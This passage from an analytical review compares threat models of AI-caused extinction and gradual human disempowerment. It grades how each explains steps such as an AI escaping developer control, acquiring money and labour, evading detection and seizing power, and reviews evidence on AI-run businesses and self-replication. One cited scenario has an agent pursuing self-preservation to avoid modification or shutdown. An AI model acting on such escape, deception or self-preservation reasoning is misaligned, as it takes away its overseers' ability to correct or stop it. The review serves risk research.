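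The Dutch example supports the point about order better than it supports the figure of 0.01 per cent, which leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting. The bombers belonged to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. Neither suggestion explains how the AI would come to rule a country, and the Observatory concedes that all of this is speculative. The reply makes extinction easier to explain by assuming a seizure of power, the step that Carlsmith and Dung also leave abstract.

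The Observatory also objects that the pathogen scenario requires capable robots, when an AI could hire or persuade humans instead. In The Sociable's account, the scenario requires either human help or robots, so the team had allowed for this. Robots become essential only later, when few people are left to help.

The Observatory also says the authors propose to "wait and see" on policy, which is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's article. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development but recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. The first three would make extinction harder to cause whatever an AI's motives, and even if no AI was involved.

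One reader complained in the comments that the post never names a strategy the RAND team missed. This reader accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman system, but argued that such a system would still have a limited set of tools, so a critic should first produce a counterexample. The same reader thought the argument about loss of control moved the goalposts, because RAND had chosen to study only methods capable of causing extinction. Someone replied that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it, and that an AI would have billions of years.

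The reply is right that control is relevant. RAND asked whether AI could cause extinction, and an AI that took control of humanity before killing everyone would still have caused it. Whether the Observatory needs a counterexample depends on what it wants to establish. It doesn't need a fourth scenario to show that three failed ones don't prove humanity safe. But the post's title makes the stronger claim that AI *could* cause extinction, and that needs a scenario. The Observatory could provide one without describing any weapon, by explaining how an AI would gain authority over people who could still cut off its electricity.

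## Analyses in which control is lost gradually

An AI that takes over by force must deal with people who could cut off its electricity. Two analyses avoid this difficulty because no AI in them has to seize power. Kasirzadeh describes many smaller harms that weaken society until one more shock destroys it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of their conference paper) doesn't require such a shock. In this account, people lose influence because the economy, culture and the state stop depending on them.

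### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh gives the name "decisive hypothesis" to the usual view that an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or a permanent decline. The alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and reduce society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

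Her explanation uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It has four stages:

1. Perturbation: something goes wrong locally, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation: connections carry the effects elsewhere, as when a trading error sets off automated responses across a market.
3. Cascade: the effects grow, because a failed component overloads its neighbours or one AI builds on another's mistakes.
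4. Transition: the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass shattering under pressure.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence causes the disturbance and can reach almost everything. In an accumulative one, many ordinary AI systems each disturb some part of the economy, politics or the military, and the disturbances reinforce each other. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

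Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

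The trigger doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents could be disastrous for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the earlier damage contributed. A regional blackout of a kind that people coped with in 2025 but couldn't in 2040 would illustrate the hypothesis better. Kasirzadeh also doesn't explain who carries out the attack or how it gets past the grids' defences.

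### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. People can act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on human work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

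People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the competitive pressure that Sotala also describes will lead firms to replace them. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them even more attractive. As wages disappear, companies have less reason to produce what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of US GDP has stayed "remarkably stable" at around 60 per cent for over a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing that it fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, so it was less stable than they suggest. The paper also estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share. This is compatible with what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer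 while their say in the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

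States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. AI could provide a state with both revenue and a police force. The comparison has limits, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Supporting this step would require explaining which institutions protected Norway and whether they would survive automation.

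Changes in one of these areas can make the others less accountable. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for money, and the government gets its money from the companies, so citizens lose some of the leverage they had as taxpayers. The companies can also use their profits to lobby politicians and influence public opinion.

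In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit uses "shell game" to describe answering a worry about one institution by pointing to another. States can regulate markets and culture can influence states, but all three are becoming less reliant on people at the same time.

### The steps that drop out

A gradual account doesn't need several of the steps that other analyses leave abstract. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks. The systems don't have to steal money or computers, because companies and governments provide both, and they don't have to hide, because their owners want them in use. They don't have to agree to work together either, and rivalry between their owners even speeds up the process.

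Kasirzadeh's account also requires no agreement among AI systems, but its cyberattack raises some of the earlier questions again, because someone must have the means to attack three continents at once and must avoid being stopped.

Chin concludes from the gradual pathway that developers can't easily prevent the hazard at its source, because the hazard is capable AI, which people want. Most protection would have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Chin's chain of events runs from AI that replaces workers to people who can't afford to survive, and it needs an explanation of why welfare payments or investment income would not support them.

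### Thresholds and permanence

Neither account specifies how much damage or dependence is too much. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to set critical thresholds, including expert consensus and historical precedents, but says the values themselves are beyond the scope of her paper. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open research questions.

Part of the difficulty is defining what humanity would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control system. A civilisation has no equivalent of a company checking whether its managers still make the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and warn that the scale is uncalibrated. The scale also does not specify how influence is divided, so a society ruled by a small elite is hard to place on it.

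The speed of repair may matter more than the exact threshold. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, AI-related harms remove 5 points a year, and repairs restore 4. Resilience falls to a threshold of 40 after 60 years, or a threshold of 20 after 80. If repairs restore 5 points a year, it never reaches either. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries but shows fragility rising overall. The diagram is illustrative, and the paper gives no measurements showing that damage would outpace repair.

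The claim that the loss of control is permanent needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki require both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would rationally keep using AI instead. This identifies a mechanism, but the paper too leaves open where the threshold lies.

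*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models dependence mathematically, assuming that people relearn skills at a rate that depends on how much skill they have left. In a simplified version, skill grows by 20 per cent of its current level each year. A society with half its former skill recovers in about four years, while one with 1 per cent takes about 25. Hospitals could run badly throughout that time, but the loss would not be permanent. In the full model, the dependent state is nearly inescapable. Existing evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss but not its critical threshold, which researchers could test by checking whether people recover skills more slowly than they lost them.

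### Voters, courts and markets

A gradual loss of control gives people time to notice and object, which they may not have in a sudden incident. Both accounts therefore have to explain why years of warning would not be enough.

Voters might get the warning late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Politicians could also come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, so that elections continued but changed less. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. This explains why one country might hesitate to act alone, but it explains less well why all of them would fail to agree, especially once the harm was obvious.

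Courts can usually act only when someone has broken a rule. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that accumulative harms are hard to assess because they can develop without any single event that clearly violates a requirement. Legislatures can write new rules for such harms, as they have for pollution, so the response again depends on voters.

Some evidence about markets comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude to find those that could distort people's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average,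 so a company that trained its AI on these ratings could make the problem worse. The share of such conversations also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the study could not determine. The study covers individuals, though, and doesn't show that institutions depend less on people.

### Is the accumulation shown or assumed?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume too much. They describe feedback that makes matters worse, he says, but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People organise against technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike over AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so the European Union might protect workers who would lose their jobs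 elsewhere. Jedlička thinks these differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

Jedlička overstates how far the two accounts ignore resistance. Kasirzadeh includes it in her surveillance example, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would be, so his main complaint stands. His historical evidence doesn't settle the question, since he concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He also accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

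Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread but not why nobody could recover, and connected countries can also help each other. The second objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. Those simulations could show whether the harms she describes would accumulate, but the paper doesn't contain any.

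Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) criticises Kulveit and colleagues on different grounds. Davidson argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other capital, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. He expects this to concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from all humans. He also thinks their paper is not concrete enough about how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose control, given that they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming.

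Kulveit replied in the comments that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellions and the threat of more, and that Charles I was beheaded. The example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they would lose that power without resisting.

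Davidson then tried to construct a better version of the argument. His version has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over control, because doing so is profitable. Governments can't reach a deal because verifying another country's AI would require inspecting its training data, which that country won't allow. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. His version specifies what could stop well-informed leaders from cooperating, which the original leaves vague.

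### The grades

| Step | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | Named | Not needed |
| Loss of developer control | Not needed | Not needed |
| Physical resources | Named | Explained |
| Detection and response | Explained | Explained |
| Coordination between AI systems | Not needed | Not needed |
| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | Explained | Explained |
| Irreversibility | Named | Explained |

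Kasirzadeh's grade for the catastrophic act applies to the cascade after the blackouts, because Kasirzadeh only names the attack. The "not needed" in the first row for Kulveit and colleagues is open to dispute, because Davidson thinks the convincing versions of their argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge.

Their grade for physical resources depends on people handing control to AI, as it did for Sotala and Carlsmith. They are much less clear about how AI systems would come to own wealth instead of managing it for someone else. On irreversibility, they explain why people without useful work would find it hard to strike, revolt or bargain. They don't show that people would lose every later chance to regain control, so a stricter reader could lower the irreversibility grade to "named".

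## Which steps the analyses leave abstract

Authors who describe a gradual loss of control can skip several steps that a takeover would require, so a fair comparison counts only the steps that each analysis needs. In the table below, a dash marks a step that the analysis does not need.

| Analysis | Harmful goal | Loss of developer control | Physical resources | Detection and response | Coordination between AI systems | Catastrophic act or seizure of power | Irreversibility |
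|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Explained | Explained | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent |
| Sotala | Named | Supported | Explained | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Carlsmith | Supported | Supported | Explained | Explained | Named | Named | Explained |
| Bales and colleagues | Supported | Explained | Named | Named | Named | Named | – |
| Bales, on AI takeover | Explained | – | – | Named | Named | Explained | – |
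| Dung | Explained | Explained | Named | Explained | Named | Named | Explained |
| Kasirzadeh | Named | – | Named | Explained | – | Explained | Named |
| Kulveit and colleagues | – | – | Explained | Explained | – | Explained | Explained |
| RAND | Named | Named | Named | Named | – | Supported | Supported |
| Chin | Explained | Named | Named | Named | – | Named | Named |
| June 2026 bowtie | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Named | Named |
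| Sienicki and Sienicki | Supported | Explained | Named | Explained | Named | Explained | Named |

The table omits Bales's paper on polycrisis, because its starting assumptions rule out the kind of takeover that most of these steps describe.

The twelve analyses depend on 73 steps in total. They explain or support 30 of these and omit two. They only name the other 41, with a phrase such as "in secret" instead of a mechanism.

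### Resources, response and coordination

The totals only partly match what readers of this literature might expect, which is that the analyses give the least detail on three steps: obtaining physical resources, escaping detection and response, and coordinating with other AI systems.

| Step | Analyses that need it | Absent | Named | Explained | Supported | Share abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
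| Harmful goal | 11 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 36% |
| Loss of developer control | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Physical resources | 11 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 73% |
| Detection and response | 12 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 58% |
| Coordination between AI systems | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | 12 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 58% |
| Irreversibility | 10 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 60% |

As expected, none of the eight analyses that need coordination explains it. Barrett and Baum include other AI systems mainly as a safeguard they call AI enforcement, in which one or more AIs stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala is a partial exception because it discusses multiple AIs most fully, but it covers trade and rivalry rather than joint action.

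The resources step comes next, and its 73 per cent is probably too generous to the analyses. The three analyses graded "explained" all rely on people handing resources over. If the question is how an AI would get resources nobody wanted it to have, Sotala and Carlsmith drop to "named", Kulveit and colleagues no longer need the step, and all ten remaining analyses leave it abstract.

The analyses leave detection and response abstract no more often than the catastrophic act, partly because both gradual accounts explain why years of warning might not be enough. Without those two accounts, seven of ten analyses leave detection and response abstract, and seven of nine leave resources abstract. The expectation about detection therefore fits takeover accounts better than the whole group, but in takeover accounts the catastrophic act is just as abstract as detection.

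RAND's report is the clearest exception on the catastrophic act, but its high grade covers only physical effects. It does no better than most of the other analyses on physical resources.

Irreversibility belongs on the list if detection does. It is easy to overlook because some definitions make it part of losing control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". An author who uses this definition may feel that one argument covers both steps, even though people who lack a clear path today could find one ten years later. The grades for this step are also uncertain. If a stricter reader lowered both Dung's analysis and that of Kulveit and colleagues to "named", the abstract share would rise to 80 per cent, above the share for resources.

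These percentages describe a small, hand-picked group, and Bales contributed to two of the twelve analyses. Changing a single grade moves a share by 8 to 13 percentage points, so the difference between 58 and 60 per cent is not meaningful. The gap between loss of developer control and coordination is large enough that it would remain if several grades changed.

Loss of developer control has the lowest abstract share, but that figure may understate how much the analyses leave abstract. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that writers on loss of control often don't define control. It also argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. An author can therefore describe an AI's escape from a laboratory convincingly without making clear what the people outside have lost.

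### What another survey took from the same literature

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, give some independent evidence of the pattern. They read a set of threat models, including Carlsmith's and Dung's, and extracted the properties that an AI would need for developers to lose control of it. They found eight:

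- agency
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits the training but goes wrong elsewhere)
- persuasion
- reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score behaviour)
- self-preservation
- situational awareness
- strategic deception

All eight items on the list are properties of the AI itself. Autonomous replication comes closest to involving physical resources, since copies need computers to run on, but no item covers money, factories, institutional responses or cooperation between AIs.

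This is partly because they searched mostly for capabilities and excluded cases in which people hand over decisions to AI, where the accounts of resources are strongest. A list of capabilities would not include a slow regulator, but it could have included earning money or working with other AIs, and theirs includes neither.

Their summary of Dung's argument gives four premises and leaves out the fifth, that a capable and misaligned AI would succeed if it tried. The omission is understandable, because Dung's definition of "capable" nearly guarantees that premise. But someone who knew the argument only from this summary would not learn that it depends on the AI succeeding.

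Uuk and colleagues then rated 19 experimental studies of the eight properties. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, while the two studies of autonomous replication conflicted. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the systems they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Even strong results on all eight properties would mostly concern an AI's goals and its escape from developers, the two steps that the analyses already describe best.

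### Does detail follow discipline?

One might expect philosophers to give most detail on goals, risk engineers on barriers, and security analysts on physical effects.

Philosophers fit the pattern expected of their field most closely. Carlsmith, Dung, Bales, and Bales and colleagues all explain the AI's harmful goal or give reasons for assuming it. Kasirzadeh, also a philosopher, only names the goal and instead details how failures spread through society. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is another exception. It borrows a bargaining model from the study of war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so the model has to explain why they don't make a deal. One obstacle would be a lack of information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The two sides might also be unable to rely on each other's promises. The model helps explain how a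 conflict could begin, which most of the philosophers skip. It is less helpful for explaining how an AI would get the resources to fight, because it starts with two sides that can already hurt each other.

Some philosophers have also considered how people might respond. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three sceptical arguments, including the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which concerns people's opportunities to step in.

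Risk engineers do draw barriers, but they seldom explain how the barriers would fail. Of the four analyses that use fault trees, bowties or causal chains, only Sienicki and Sienicki get beyond "named" on detection and response. Even they express part of the problem in terms that nobody can yet measure:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

G is the gap between C_AI, what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control, society's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt them. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither C_AI nor C_control has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because the existing margin may be large.

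Two other engineering papers follow the same pattern. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample bowtie diagram for loss of control. Its barriers include limits on computing power, tools for interpreting AI systems and internationally coordinated shutdown protocols. One of its consequences is simply "AI acquires new resources". The diagram is meant to illustrate a technique, so expecting much more detail would be unfair.

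*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method for finding the causes of accidents in the exchange of commands and feedback between a controller and a system. In one entry, about a kill switch, the AI has goals its designer didn't intend and obeys only commands that don't conflict with them. An engineer can learn from this that control breaks down after somebody gives the command, but not how the AI could keep running if somebody cut its power.

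Security analysts are harder to judge, because RAND's report is the only security analysis in the table, and its team consisted of a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) instead asks how outsiders could detect a loss of control from publicly available information. In one of its two threat models, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates "compute, labour, finance, energy, physical infrastructure". This list is more precise than most authors give, but it only names things to acquire. The accompanying scenario begins with the agent's motive, as a philosopher's might. After a routine update to its reward function, the agent starts trying to preserve itself because it expects an evaluation to lead to its modification or shutdown.

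An author's choice of question seems to predict which steps are detailed better than the author's field does. RAND's team set motive aside and studied physical effects. Bales assumed that AI would become powerful and examined what people would then lose. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher, and Kulveit and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference, but both chose to study slow processes, and both explain the failure to respond and the final loss.

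### Joining the detailed parts

None of the twelve analyses supports every step it needs. Kulveit and colleagues come nearest to a complete account because they explain all four of their steps, but they support none of them. Among the takeover accounts, Carlsmith explains or supports five of seven steps and leaves coordination and the seizure of power abstract. The June 2026 bowtie assigns a number to every barrier but explains none of them.

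Readers could perhaps build an almost complete chain from the best parts of each analysis. They could take the harmful goal and the slow political response from Carlsmith, a company that releases its AI under competitive pressure and gives the AI money and staff from Sotala, and the physical effects and the reasons why nobody would recover from RAND's geoengineering scenario. The combined chain would appear to lack only coordination.

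The parts don't fit together, however, because competitive pressure leads many companies to release AIs, while RAND's scenarios need only one. RAND's team could ignore the other AIs, but anyone using the combined chain would have to explain why rival AIs didn't interfere, or how they came to cooperate. Joining the parts therefore leaves more about coordination unexplained.

The AI in RAND's scenario has to work in secret, but Sotala's corporate AI gets its resources because people know about it and want it to succeed. An analysis that combined the two would have to explain how the AI hid such a project from the employees and suppliers it relied on.

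Carlsmith's account of political failure doesn't easily apply to an attempt to make the planet uninhabitable either, because governments that were slow to act on climate change might still notice the preparations.

The same problem affects probabilities, because each one must be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose one author puts the chance of an AI gaining control of a large company at 50 per cent, and another gives a hidden AI a 40 per cent chance of staying unnoticed. Multiplying them gives 20 per cent, but the 40 per cent was for an AI that nobody was watching. If an AI in charge of a well-known company had only a 10 per cent chance of keeping its plan secret, the right answer would be 5 per cent.

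The seven steps have 21 such connections to check, one for each pair. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs of quantities that might affect each other grows much faster than the number of quantities. Five quantities have ten pairs, and ten have 45. Most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. They also find that the people who build scenarios and the people who estimate probabilities often work separately.

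Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, could make these connections explicit. But standard ones can't directly represent the feedback loops that the gradual accounts depend on. Uuk and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They declined to combine their eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control because there is no validated model of how the properties work together.

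Parts of different analyses fit together better when they all describe people voluntarily handing control to AI. Sotala explains why companies would put AI in charge, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could then lose their influence. This chain of events requires no secret project or agreement between AIs. But it ends in disempowerment, so RAND's work on extinction doesn't strengthen it.

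### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a related lack of detail in a much larger group of publications. Some web pages wrongly credit their review, *AI going rogue?* (*AI and Ethics*), to Milton Mueller.

On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science. They looked for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and for work on "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 233 records, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. Removing 45 duplicates left 188, and checking the abstracts for relevance left 110. They dropped another 29 after reading the full papers, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper in the final group.

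They also asked which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers discuss, such as chips, training data, investment and politics. They report that almost no paper does this adequately, and that most present AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep growing. The exceptions they name include a paper by Thorstad on the physical limits to shrinking transistors, and one by Leggett that compares runaway AI to a corporate economy driven by returns to capital. They don't give a figure for "almost no paper", so nobody can compare this finding directly with the 73 per cent for physical resources.

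The questions also differ, since Bareis and colleagues ask what would have to be in place for anyone to develop an uncontrollable AI, while the resources step concerns what the AI would have to acquire once it existed. Thorstad's discussion of transistors bears on the development of AI but doesn't explain how an existing AI would pay for a factory. Carlsmith's discussion of people handing over power bears on what an existing AI could acquire, but not on how it would be developed. The two findings agree only on the general point that many authors describe an AI's abilities at length without describing the suppliers, owners and officials it would have to deal with.

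The date of the search matters because the literature has since changed. Dung's paper is in both the review and the table, but the review could not have included seven of the table's twelve analyses, because they came out later or had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Two of those seven, Kasirzadeh's published article and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, cover wages, markets and governments more fully than any of the others. A new search might find more exceptions.

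The choice of databases also limits the result. Bareis and colleagues found many bold and poorly supported claims even in peer-reviewed work, and they acknowledge that critical work seems to appear elsewhere. Their search terms may have caused them to miss more of it, since a study of who owns the world's data centres could be highly relevant without mentioning extinction.

Bareis and colleagues also suggest that social conditions may get so little attention because few social scientists write these papers. Computer scientists and engineers dominate, along with some analytical philosophers. This explanation is plausible for the papers they read, but the fullest account of institutions in the table came from a machine learning conference, so having a technical audience evidently doesn't stop researchers from writing about wages and elections.

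## How an AI system would obtain money, equipment and labour

Most analyses in which an AI must obtain physical resources name this step without explaining how it would happen. Part of the problem is that "gains resources" covers several different achievements, and evidence about one may not apply to another. For example, an AI that can do a freelancer's work may still have no bank account to receive the fee. A specific explanation of how an AI gains resources would answer seven questions.

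| Question | Digital or physical | What an author would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Digital | Who pays the system, and whether it earns more than it costs to run |
| Accounts and legal standing | Digital, but banks and courts decide | Whose name is on the accounts and contracts, and why that person or company doesn't cancel them |
| Computing power | Physical machines that the system uses remotely | Who owns the machines, and why the owner leaves them running |
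| Premises and equipment | Physical | How the system gets the use of them, and who could shut it out |
| Human workers | Digital hiring, often physical work | Why people follow its instructions, and when they would refuse |
| Robots | Physical | Whether enough robots can do the work, and how the system comes to direct them |
| Maintenance and supplies once people stop cooperating | Physical | What replaces the technicians, spare parts and fuel that people provide |

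### Paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could do real freelance jobs. They bought samples of finished work from freelancers, along with the instructions and files for each job, and gave the instructions and files to the agents. The 240 projects ranged from architecture and game development to data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared each AI's work with the freelancer's and voted on whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's work.

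The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. There is now much less reason to doubt that an AI could support itself by freelancing than there was in 2025.

The sums are still small compared with what many pathways need. Manus successfully completed jobs worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so it tended to succeed on cheaper jobs. If Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive jobs, its work would be worth about $59,000. To raise even $1 billion towards a chip factory, an AI would have to earn that amount about 17,000 times, before paying for its own computing. Many copies could work at once, but they might run out of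 clients, and prices would probably fall as they competed.

The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do to get paid. The agents didn't have to find clients, agree a price or collect the money, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires dealing with the client or working in a team.

### Businesses run by AI

Trials in which an AI runs a small business cover more of these steps. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, but loss-making weeks became rare with newer models, better tools and a rule that Claude must check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claude still had to check with a person before buying anything, and people delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

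Andon Labs, the safety start-up that equipped the office shop, has since given AI agents larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona got $21,000 to run a café. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

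Both agents were better at setting up a business than at making money. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including set-up costs and purchases such as 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. In November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and the cost of running Mona often matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). In San Francisco, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

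An AI that can't pay for its own computing depends on someone who will, and this dependence is a serious problem if it tries to escape its owners. But these results may understate what AI can do now. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best current models, and a quiet gift shop is a poor test of whether an AI could make money in another trade, such as software.

### Contracts and staff

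The trials give clearer evidence on hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

Luna depends on Andon Labs for legal standing. The company signed the lease in San Francisco, provided the card and formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay. Luna can act only through the company, which could withdraw its permission at any time. Andon has also released a preview of Pion, software that gives agents access to email, phones and banking so that they can run other organisations. Those organisations would also have owners who could withdraw permission.

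Hiring people doesn't guarantee that they will obey. One of Luna's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an article that Slashdot quotes, that he sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna was also slow to use its authority. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon's staff eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

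An AI that relied on workers to cause a catastrophe would need far more obedience from them than one running a shop. An author would have to explain why the workers carried on once they, or the police, realised what the work was for.

### Computing power and copies

An AI could also expand its workforce by running more copies of itself. Some researchers evaluate this ability by putting a model in a test environment and checking whether it can set up a working copy. Uuk and colleagues reviewed two such studies, which had conflicting results.

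If the evaluators provided the computers, even a clear success in the test would show that the model could handle the software, but not how it could get computers of its own. Every computer outside the test has an owner who pays for the electricity and can switch it off.

The café's accounts give some idea of how much an agent must earn to keep running. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls rapidly each year, so an agent that can't cover its costs today might soon be able to. An AI trying to run many copies of the most capable model would find it harder to cover its costs, because it would be competing with everyone else for the best chips.

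### Robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if advanced AI could act through robots. They estimate that millions of robots are already in use, including self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business machines. Their greatest concern is a robot that can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI model on its own hardware. If people bought millions of these, an adversary might be "one software update" away from using them.

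Very few robots come close to that description today. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many of each kind manufacturers made in 2025:

| Kind of robot | Production in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million |
| Drones | 16 million |
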